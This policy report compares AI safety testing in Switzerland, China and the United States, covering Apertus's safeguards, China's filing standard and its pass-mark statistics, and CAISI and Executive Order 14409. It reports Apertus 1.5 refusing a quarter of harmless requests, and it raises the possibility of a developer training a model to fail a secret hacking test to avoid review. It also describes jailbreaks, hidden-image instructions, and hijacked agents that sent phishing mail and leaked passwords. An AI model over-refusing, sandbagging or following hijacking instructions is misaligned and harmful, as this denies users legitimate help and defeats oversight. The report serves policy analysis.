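Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that, for an open model, they must rely on what the training data leaves the model unable to do. However, the filters they describe deal with copyright, privacy and abuse, not knowledge about weapons, and would leave a chemistry textbook untouched. Apertus therefore probably performs poorly as a weapons adviser because its general ability is limited. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. The developers are working to improve the model, and this protection shrinks as it improves.

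### Safeguards that a downloader can ignore

After the first stage of training, the team taught Apertus to follow the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and privacy. One article requires the model to refuse harmful requests. For about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects, the team used another AI model to rate possible answers against the charter from 1 to 9, then trained Apertus to favour the answers with high ratings.

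The team surveyed 163 residents to find out whether the charter reflected Swiss opinion. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. The Swiss method is more open than that of Taiwan's digital ministry, which has not explained how it establishes the consensus behind its values test. The survey was not a very demanding test, though, since few people anywhere would object to accurate answers or polite language. The team also did not ask residents whether particular model answers applied the charter correctly.

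Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made those judgments. It is a surprising judge of Swiss neutrality, because officials in Taiwan and Japan worry about Chinese models' political answers. The team checked Qwen's ratings by having it make good answers gradually worse and testing whether it ranked the versions correctly. This check can show that Qwen can distinguish good answers from bad ones, but not that it is impartial about Taiwan or Tibet.

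The team also published the base models, which have had none of this training, so downloaders can avoid it without any technical skill. They can also leave out the recommended system prompt, a set of standing instructions that summarises the charter.

Personal data needed a safeguard that worked after release, because people may ask for their details to be deleted when thousands of copies of the model are already in use. Under the usage policy, the developers would regularly release a file of hash values, which are codes computed from pieces of text. A user's software could compare the model's output with these codes and block any match, and the file would not have to list people's names openly. *Apertus 70B 2509*, the Swiss AI Initiative's download page for the larger model, advised users to apply the filter every six months but said that none was available yet.

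The page for the next version, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still offers no filter. It tells users to download new weights every six months, and the developers intend to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on their training data. Anyone who has adapted the model would then have to adapt it again. The new weights may also retain the data that people asked to have deleted, because the team made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, and omitting data from later training does not reliably remove it from a model.

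Legal terms only weakly constrain people who download the model. To get version 1.5 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, users must accept a usage policy and give an email address, which lets the developers notify them of updates. But in *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum argues that anyone who receives a copy from another user has to follow only the Apache licence, which contains no usage policy.

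### What European law asks of an open model

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, a month before Apertus was released. Article 53 gives every provider four main duties: keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and opt-outs, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

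The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24, about two-thirds of the threshold. Version 1.5 added 2 trillion training tokens to the original 15 trillion, which would bring the number of operations to roughly three-quarters of the threshold. The Act therefore did not require the Swiss team to run its safety tests before release.

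Switzerland is not a member of the EU, but the Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A team that wanted European users therefore had little choice but to meet the basic duties. The team also hoped that companies and public bodies would build on Apertus, which would be easier for them if the model's data was lawful. EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, mentions the Act's transparency duties alongside Swiss data protection and copyright law. The team also published its full training recipe, which the Act does not require.

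In June 2026, the developers still advertised Apertus on the Swiss AI Initiative home page as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements", and gave opt-outs, personal data and memorisation as examples. The phrase does not cover whether the model refuses dangerous requests, though a buyer could easily read it as a safety certificate. By November the developers had replaced it with a more general claim about responsible development.

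### Version 1.5 and the tests since release

The team published 16 smaller models, called Apertus Mini, in June 2026. Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July (CSCS, 2026). It accepts images and sound and is better than the previous version at using other software. These abilities create new risks. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a picture.

The developers widened their manual tests accordingly. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists pre-release tests for instructions hidden in images, help with cyberattacks, sexual abuse and defamation, as well as the earlier subjects. The developers also added WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Its scores are a firmer basis for comparison than a tester's impression. The Swiss AI Initiative page for the smaller model also lists MultiJail and PolygloToxicityPrompts, which cover some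 of the Swiss languages that the earlier benchmarks had missed. Both include Italian, and PolygloToxicityPrompts also includes German and French, but neither covers Romansh. The technical report did not appear until October. For more than two months, people could download the model while its page named the safety benchmarks without giving the scores.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two versions. It reports how often HarmBench requests succeeded in English, in translation, and after adaptation to other cultures, as well as how often models refused harmless requests.

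| Model | English | Translated | Culturally adapted | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.0, 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

The larger first version was more than twice as likely to comply with a translated request as with an English one. The LinguaSafe results had not shown this weakness. Part of LinguaSafe tests whether a model can pick unsafe requests from a list, and a model may identify a request as unsafe and still answer it.

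The smaller model has become much safer by this measure, but it now refuses a quarter of harmless requests. Users annoyed by this can switch to the old version or the base model, so a very cautious open-weight model may protect fewer people than one would expect from its score. The result is also weak evidence about the larger version 1.5, which did not receive the smaller model's final stage of charter training.

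No government evaluation body appears to have published a safety test of either version, but companies have tested the models for their own purposes. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Liip, a Zurich agency, tried Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 was more likely than its predecessor to decline to answer when it lacked information, but it still kept to its sources less well than commercial models did. This is partly a safety finding, because an invented answer about a permit or a benefit can do harm.

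By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community manager knew of over a hundred versions made by others. One belongs to Singapore's SEA-LION project, whose users may benefit more than the Swiss from the tests in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. Another is MeditronFO, a system for building medical models, which EPFL researchers based partly on Apertus. The researchers cannot rely on the original tests as evidence of safety, because the first version of Apertus gave worse medical answers in smaller languages and their own training may have changed the model's behaviour.

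## China: security assessment and registration before a public service opens

A company that wants to open a generative AI chatbot to the public in China must first assess its safety and register it with the authorities. The company runs most of the tests itself, as the Swiss developers did, but officials review the results and can stop the service from opening. They have this power even over companies that the state has never funded, while the evaluation bodies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan do not have it at all. But the required tests mostly concern what a model writes. A service can pass them and still leak data or occasionally give a very dangerous answer.

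### Which services need a filing

Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model or use one internally without a filing.

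The duty to assess and file applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This criterion predates the chatbots, and the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) describes it in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what a news or video app displays next. The criterion is imprecise, but a chatbot that answers the public's questions about the news clearly meets it.

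Many companies do not run their own model. A travel app, for example, may send its customers' questions to a model that another company has already filed. Such apps need only register with the local cyberspace office. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), apps already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

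The rules apply to services, which leaves a gap for open-weight models. China's national standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through a user interface, a programming interface or similar means. A developer who only uploads weights to a download site is probably not a provider under this definition, so the standard would not require tests before the upload. The same developer needs a filing to run a public chatbot with the model, but the weights may already be public by then. Officials therefore have less control over the weights, which nobody can recall once they are public, than over the chatbot.

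Models that run on a user's phone fall between these cases. The standard requires the phone to activate the service through official channels, check the model's output against a list of keywords and keep safety logs. The provider must also send security updates when the phone is online. Three of the services that completed their filing in September and October 2026 run on phones.

### From self-assessment to the public list

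The procedure usually has five steps:

1. The provider tests its training data, its model and its safeguards against the technical standard, or pays an outside agency to do so.
2. It writes an assessment report and sends it to the cyberspace office of its province or city. The application normally also contains the user agreement, the rules for the people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
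3. The local office reviews the documents and can question the model itself, usually through a test account.
4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the application, may test the service again, and completes the filing if it is satisfied.
5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, which it has been updating about every two months.

TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, provides the guidance for the assessment report. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces an English translation. The provider must mark each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and must supply evidence or reasons. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must all sign the report.

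A failed test does not automatically end the application. The provider can argue that another measure is just as safe, or describe how it will meet the requirement later. The report's conclusion is then that the service partly meets the requirements, and officials decide whether that is enough. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* calls the 2024 document an essential tool for the regulators who assess services, so officials probably ask much the same questions as the provider did, though the document does not specify how many they should ask.

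Beijing's city government says that filing there now takes two months on average, after it began giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Filing may take longer elsewhere, because Beijing's officials have had more practice than most. The city had about 30% of all filed services in January 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*, 2026). It is unclear whether the two months include the company's own tests or the time it spends correcting an application.

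By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had completed a registration. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New filings rose during 2026, from 48 in January and February (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026)) to 124 in July and August (Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)) and 133 in September and October. The totals do not show the number of models or companies, since one company may file several services, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

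The most recent figure equals an average of more than two completed filings a day. Local offices share the work, but at that rate the central regulator cannot spend long on each service.

Providers often update a model after it has passed. The rules require them to reassess it after an important update, but they can do so themselves. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the details of only one of the more than 1,100 filed services. Most updates evidently do not lead to a new entry, so the model people use today may differ a good deal from the one officials reviewed.

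### What the provider has to test

On 1 November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over most of the tests in the 2024 document. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text in English. GB/T marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but the introduction links this one to the management of filings, so applicants have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped to draft it, along with universities and a police research institute. As with Kakao in South Korea, companies that take the test helped to write its rules, though not its questions.

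The standard starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider must not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must check the data again and then filter everything that remains. The 5% limit applies to the source as a whole, so a provider can still use a site with 4% of such material after filtering it.

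The provider then has to meet these pass marks:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
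| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The 2024 document has the same pass marks. It requires two separate software checks of the answers, one with keywords and one with a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), whereas the national standard combines these checks. The Chinese text of the national standard also applies the minimum of 4,000 items separately to text, images, sound and video.

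Under the last two rows, a model can fail by refusing too few questions or too many. A chatbot that declined anything remotely sensitive would fail because it would refuse more than 15 of the 300 ordinary questions. The smaller Apertus 1.5 would probably fail too, since it refused a quarter of harmless requests on a different benchmark.

The questions come from three banks that the provider builds. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the other two at least 500 each. The provider should update all three every month. The national standard also requires questions in every language the service supports, a rule that Apertus 1.0 would not have met.

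A separate keyword library of at least 10,000 words, updated weekly, helps filter data and check answers. But the 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. A keyword filter may catch some of the bad answers that the test permits, so users should see fewer than the test figure suggests.

Letting providers write the questions is the weakest part of the procedure. If half the question bank consists of easy questions that the model always answers acceptably, the model needs to handle only 80% of the difficult half to reach 90% overall. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require providers to keep the final test questions out of training. Officials can correct for this by asking their own questions, provided the company has not seen them.

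### Political content and other risks

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The standard sorts these risks into five groups and requires the main question bank to have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other three.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
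| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | by ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | copyright, trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | physical and mental health, reputation, privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | 40 | false or useless medical advice |

The first group mixes political risks with other kinds, although its title suggests that all eight are political. Three are plainly about protecting the state: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the country's image, and encouraging separatism. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography would appear on many countries' lists. "False and harmful information" and "other prohibited content" could cover a fake cancer cure or an accurate report that the government dislikes.

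By this count, the three plainly political risks account for at least 150 of the 1,130 questions that the minimums require, or about 13%. The provider chooses how to distribute the other 870 questions in a bank of the minimum size, so the actual share may be higher.

The ordinary questions used to test for excessive refusal must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as age and health. A model therefore cannot pass by refusing to discuss Chinese history; it must answer without harming the country's image. Under the standard, providers should also bring answers closer to scientific common sense and "mainstream perception". This is reasonable for chemistry, but in history it favors an official view over a well-documented minority view. American testers have marked some of DeepSeek's political answers as inaccurate, so a developer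 could find it hard to satisfy both governments with one model.

The list omits some of the most serious dangers. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these. The national standard omits the passage. An answer that helped someone make a poison could still count as a danger to health or as promoting terrorism, but no rule requires providers to test their models with such a request. The standard requires monitoring for attacks on the model, such as hidden instructions, but sets no pass mark for resisting them.

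### A service with a true rate of 88%

How strict the 90% mark looks depends on how much luck is involved. Suppose a service would acceptably answer 88% of all the questions testers might ask. Testers ask it 1,000 of them, and it must answer at least 900 acceptably.

The calculation rests on some assumptions. Testers draw the questions at random from a very large pool, each answer has the same 0.88 chance of being acceptable regardless of the others, and the markers make no mistakes. The number of acceptable answers, X, then follows a binomial distribution, the same kind that describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin:

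- The expected number of acceptable answers is 1,000 × 0.88 = 880.
- The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation from one test to the next, is √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 10.3.
- The service needs 20 answers more than expected, or nearly two standard deviations.
- Adding up the probabilities of every result from 900 to 1,000 gives P(X ≥ 900) ≈ 2.7%.

A service slightly below the mark therefore fails about 97% of the time. By the same method, a service with a true rate of exactly 90% passes about 53% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% passes about 99% of the time. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish a service slightly below the mark from one slightly above it.

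The chance of passing falls to about 0.4% if the bank holds only the minimum 2,000 questions and the model always gives the same answer to each, because a random sample of half the bank varies less than one drawn from a large pool. But a company that took ten tests, each with a fresh random sample from the large pool, would have about a 24% chance of passing at least one without improving its model. Neither standard limits the number of attempts or requires the provider to report the failed ones.

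A more serious problem is that all failures count equally. A rude remark about people from one province lowers the score as much as working instructions for a poison, and a service can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 140 on other people's rights, the group that includes health and privacy. A model that failed all 140 and answered the rest well would give acceptable answers to 93% of the bank and would almost certainly pass.

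A second test checks whether the model refuses questions it should not answer. Its question bank must cover every risk in the first two groups, values and discrimination, with at least 20 questions on each. If a model answered all 60 questions on the three plainly political risks, including subversion, in a minimum bank of 500 and refused the rest, its refusal rate would be 88%, and it would very probably fail the 95% test. The bank need not cover the other three groups, so health and privacy lack this second check.

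A test of 1,000 questions will almost always miss very rare failures. If one answer in 100,000 is seriously dangerous, the test has about a 1% chance of producing one, while a service that handles ten million questions a day would produce about 100 daily. To find these failures, testers need a different method. They can concentrate on one dangerous subject, use jailbreaks, and treat a single dangerous answer as a reason to delay the launch. The standard's pass rates would still be useful for common faults.

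### How the rules put domestic models first

The Interim Measures give priority to neither domestic nor foreign models. A foreign company that wants to offer a public chatbot in mainland China needs the same filing as a Chinese company. If it offers the chatbot without meeting the rules, Article 20 allows the CAC to have the service blocked by technical means.

The rule is the same for domestic and foreign developers but affects them differently. A foreign developer would have to train its model to meet China's political requirements and submit its safety report to Chinese officials, which its customers or government at home might resent. Some foreign developers do not want to enter the Chinese market under any conditions. OpenAI, for instance, has never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so ChatGPT's absence from the list does not show whether it could pass. Since officials review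 only services that someone applies to register, they test domestic models before launch but have little occasion to test foreign ones. The procedure does not protect people in China who reach a foreign chatbot through a private network.

For a time, under the 2024 document, a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model had to use one that was already filed. A start-up in Shenzhen that wanted to build on Meta's Llama would have needed someone to file Llama first, whereas it could choose a Chinese model from the list of those already filed.

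The national standard drops this clause. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) shows that it was already missing from the draft of May 2024, three months after the technical document came out. The final text only recommends that a service tell the public which base model it uses, and testers treat that item as optional.

The filing system still favours base models on the list. An app that directly calls a filed model can take the shorter route of local registration. A company that runs an unfiled foreign model on its own servers cannot, so it would presumably have to complete the national filing itself. This preference is weaker than the one in the old clause, and it has some basis in safety, since officials have at least reviewed the filed model once. But the list doesn't include scores, so every listed developer gets the same advantage,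 however well its model scored.

Providers may use foreign training data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no proportion. CSET notes that the Chinese term for "foreign" covers everything outside the mainland, so text from Taiwan and Hong Kong also counts as foreign.

### Tests outside the filing procedure

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested models since 2024. It works with an industry alliance that persuades companies to take part. Its tests are separate from the filing and cover some of the questions neglected in the standard.

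In July 2025 CAICT published ratings for 15 models used in programming: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that CAICT placed one model in its best category, "controllable risk", three in low risk, nine in medium risk and two in high risk. All three companies run public chatbots in China, so a company can go through the filing system and still have models that a state institute considers risky for a particular use. The ratings are compatible with the filings because a model that writes insecure software may still answer political and personal questions acceptably.

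CAICT's report of November 2025 describes further faults that a test of 1,000 answers could easily miss. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, 6% of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek's R1 produced touched on sensitive categories. A marker who reads only the final answer would not see these texts. Another Chinese reasoning model from 2025 gave harmful output three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. This increase is hard to judge without the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less than one from 20% to 60%. Researchers at Peking University found that a short, harmless-looking question about paths in a tree diagram could make R1 reason without end, which an attacker could use to waste a company's computing power.

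Ding points out that CAICT published most of these results without naming the models, as the Korean institute did in its study with Singapore. CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in 2026. It planned to run tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. The round was to cover coding models, AI phones and platforms for building models, among other things. Participation is voluntary, so companies with weak models can choose not to take part.

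The industry ministry has decided that existing tests are not good enough. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a new benchmark. It will measure content safety, "value alignment", robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, partly by using software to generate large numbers of unusual inputs. It will also test resistance to jailbreaks. The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped to draft. The benchmark may therefore improve the questions about risks already on the standard's list without adding weapons or self-copying to it. If the centre keeps the questions secret, providers could also lose control over their own testing.

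### Whom the procedure protects

The Chinese system has a serious case in its favor because it requires tests before a service reaches the public, sets numerical requirements that every provider knows in advance, and doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. South Korea's institute had tested far fewer models by August 2026, and none before release. In China, however, the provider's own tests probably make up much of the assessment in a typical case. ABC Color reports that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, so even a modest reduction in common faults would affect many of them.

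Several rules in the standard also serve users directly. A provider needs a person's consent, or another lawful basis, to train on their personal data. It must offer a way to complain and let users stop it from training on what they type, through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen.

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, a note on the 2024 draft of the standard, concludes that the draft deals with some cybersecurity concerns but focuses mainly on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The note's examples are broader than this conclusion suggests, and include bullying, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, which EU or South Korean officials would also object to. CSET is more measured about the technical document, and separates internationally recognised risks such as algorithmic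 bias from rules specific to China's censored internet. According to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a companion standard on training data also treats criticism of Party rule as a safety problem.

The rules for users are better evidence of political control than the list of risks is. Providers must scan what people type and publish a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. The 2024 document set the limit at three such inputs in a row or five in a day. The scan would catch both someone who keeps asking for bomb instructions and someone who keeps asking about a banned political subject. A safety test is supposed to protect the second user, but this rule could get them suspended.

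Enforcement is uneven. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. But the authorities do act on a large scale after launch. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over seven times the number of services and apps that had completed a filing or registration by the end of August. Some of the 14,000 may not have needed either, but the comparison suggests that the official list covers only part of what people use.

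The most damaging evidence comes from Chinese police inspections of models and services that had already gone through filing or registration. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results on 6 December 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. Some leading developers had relied entirely on their suppliers to vet and train data labellers, although the standard requires providers to train and examine these workers. More than 200 services lacked documents for China's general cybersecurity scheme.

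The inspectors found that attackers could bypass some models' protections and obtain personal identity details or passwords for other systems. Many companies also believed that the developer of a filed model was responsible for every app built on it. The bureau rejected this and stressed that filing is a condition for entering the market, not proof of safety. It thought most operators focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" while neglecting control over data.

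Providers had some reason to do that, since the standard sets pass marks for a model's answers but not for its resistance to attack. The bureau now wants companies to include fixing security faults in their reviews before launch. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped to draft the standard, said that China does not require regular red-teaming of its most advanced models and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time.

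## United States and United Kingdom: who tests American models first

In the United States and the United Kingdom, the government examines models that private companies build. American officials see American models before release because the developers have agreed to it, but they see Chinese models only after release. British testers also see American models early, but their access depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as they learned in September 2026, of the White House.

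### The agreements behind American testing

CAISI, the main American tester, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

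Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta, whose Llama weights the Taiwanese and Singaporean teams used, is not one of them.

The agreements cover tests before and after release, often on models with weakened safeguards or none. They also let CAISI run tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. Classified settings matter most for weapons, because an evaluator may need secret material to check whether a model's advice on a biological weapon is correct, and a correct answer may itself have to stay secret.

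The May 2026 announcement sets no minimum period of access and no test result that would delay a launch. CAISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, so one small office both examines the companies and manages the government's relations with them. A Chinese company, by contrast, must complete a filing before it opens a chatbot to the public.

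CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May is hard to interpret because it includes tests done before and after release, and one model may account for several of them.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned a ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

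Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the review procedure. It applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose ability to carry out cyberattacks, as measured by a classified benchmark, passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models pass after consulting other officials. Section 3 does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

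The order does not mention CAISI, and NIST's director is only one of several officials whom the responsible departments must consult. The government therefore has two voluntary ways to see a model early, through CAISI and through the NSA, and the order does not divide the work between them.

Under the executive order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The law firm Taft and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) both describe this as a review before public release, but public release can come weeks after release to partners. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, officials could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. On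 Taft's reading, they could start only on 1 September, when the banks would already be using the model. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would also comply.

The government cannot use Section 3 to stop a release, because the section states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing, publishing or distributing a model. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes this as explicitly forbidding the "FDA for AI" that some officials had proposed, a reference to the agency that approves medicines. That slightly overstates the section's effect, since it creates no such power but does not affect powers under other laws. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that companies could still release powerful models.

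The order also does not mention open-weight models. A developer of one could take part in the review, but the procedure assumes a staged release to officials, then partners, then the public. A company that uploads its weights makes them available to partners, criminals and foreign governments on the same day. The order could usefully have asked for more time to review these models.

### A classified test and its critics

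The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that officials had met the deadline and were discussing what to do next. This statement is limited evidence of how the framework works in practice. In October, the criteria for a covered model were still secret.

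Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release evaluation of frontier models. That is doubtful, because CAISI had announced three agreements for such evaluations a month earlier. The law firm is right that the order is voluntary in form but still gives the government considerable tools, including the NSA's benchmark and a review period that officials manage.

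In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA for both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, because no outsider with the right expertise can then catch a mistake. Companies also cannot tell who qualifies as a trusted partner, because no public criteria exist. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory carry out the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

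A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid review, which is a good reason to keep the test secret. Liu's plan would do so, since these centres already have secure facilities. But the centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but they might be slower to object if officials exempted a favoured company's model.

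Publishing the criteria for partners seems the easier reform. A hospital or a small bank can plan for early access only if it knows how to qualify, and publishing the criteria would not reveal any test questions.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Three American models also came under restrictions in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended first, its Mythos 5 was next placed under export limits, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a restricted launch.

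The export limits come closest to an order. According to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Export law is a more likely basis for this than Executive Order 14409, whose review is voluntary. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. A limit based on nationality could therefore cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco and perhaps some of Anthropic's own staff.

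Such a block might also explain the suspension of Fable 5. A company can restrict a model to a few dozen organisations and require each of them to keep foreigners out, but it cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot, so it may have to withdraw the model. In that case the government would not have needed a separate order against Fable 5. This is an inference, and the suspension may have had other causes.

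It is harder to tell whether the government ordered or requested the restricted initial release of GPT-5.6. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The executive order describes a milder arrangement in which developers work with the government to select trusted partners. The first users of GPT-5.6 could have been the same either way, but a company can challenge an order in court and has little to challenge if it agreed to a request.

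All three episodes concerned who could use a model. Restricting access can give defenders time to repair their systems, but it does not show whether anyone ran a safety test or what the test found.

### Chinese models after their release

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI published its first large comparison that September. It downloaded three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

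| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 answered 94%; the American models answered 8% |
| Hijacking of agents | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow the attacker, on average |
| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than V3.1 |
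| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less than V3.1, on average |

In the hijacking tests, which took place in a simulated environment, agents built on DeepSeek's models sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords. These findings are the most useful in the comparison for a company that wants to connect a model to its staff's email.

When CAISI published its findings on the three DeepSeek models, R1 had been public for eight months and V3.1, the newest, for almost six weeks. CAISI could therefore only warn people who were thinking of using them. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which included the score for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, also came after Moonshot AI had published the model's weights in November 2025.

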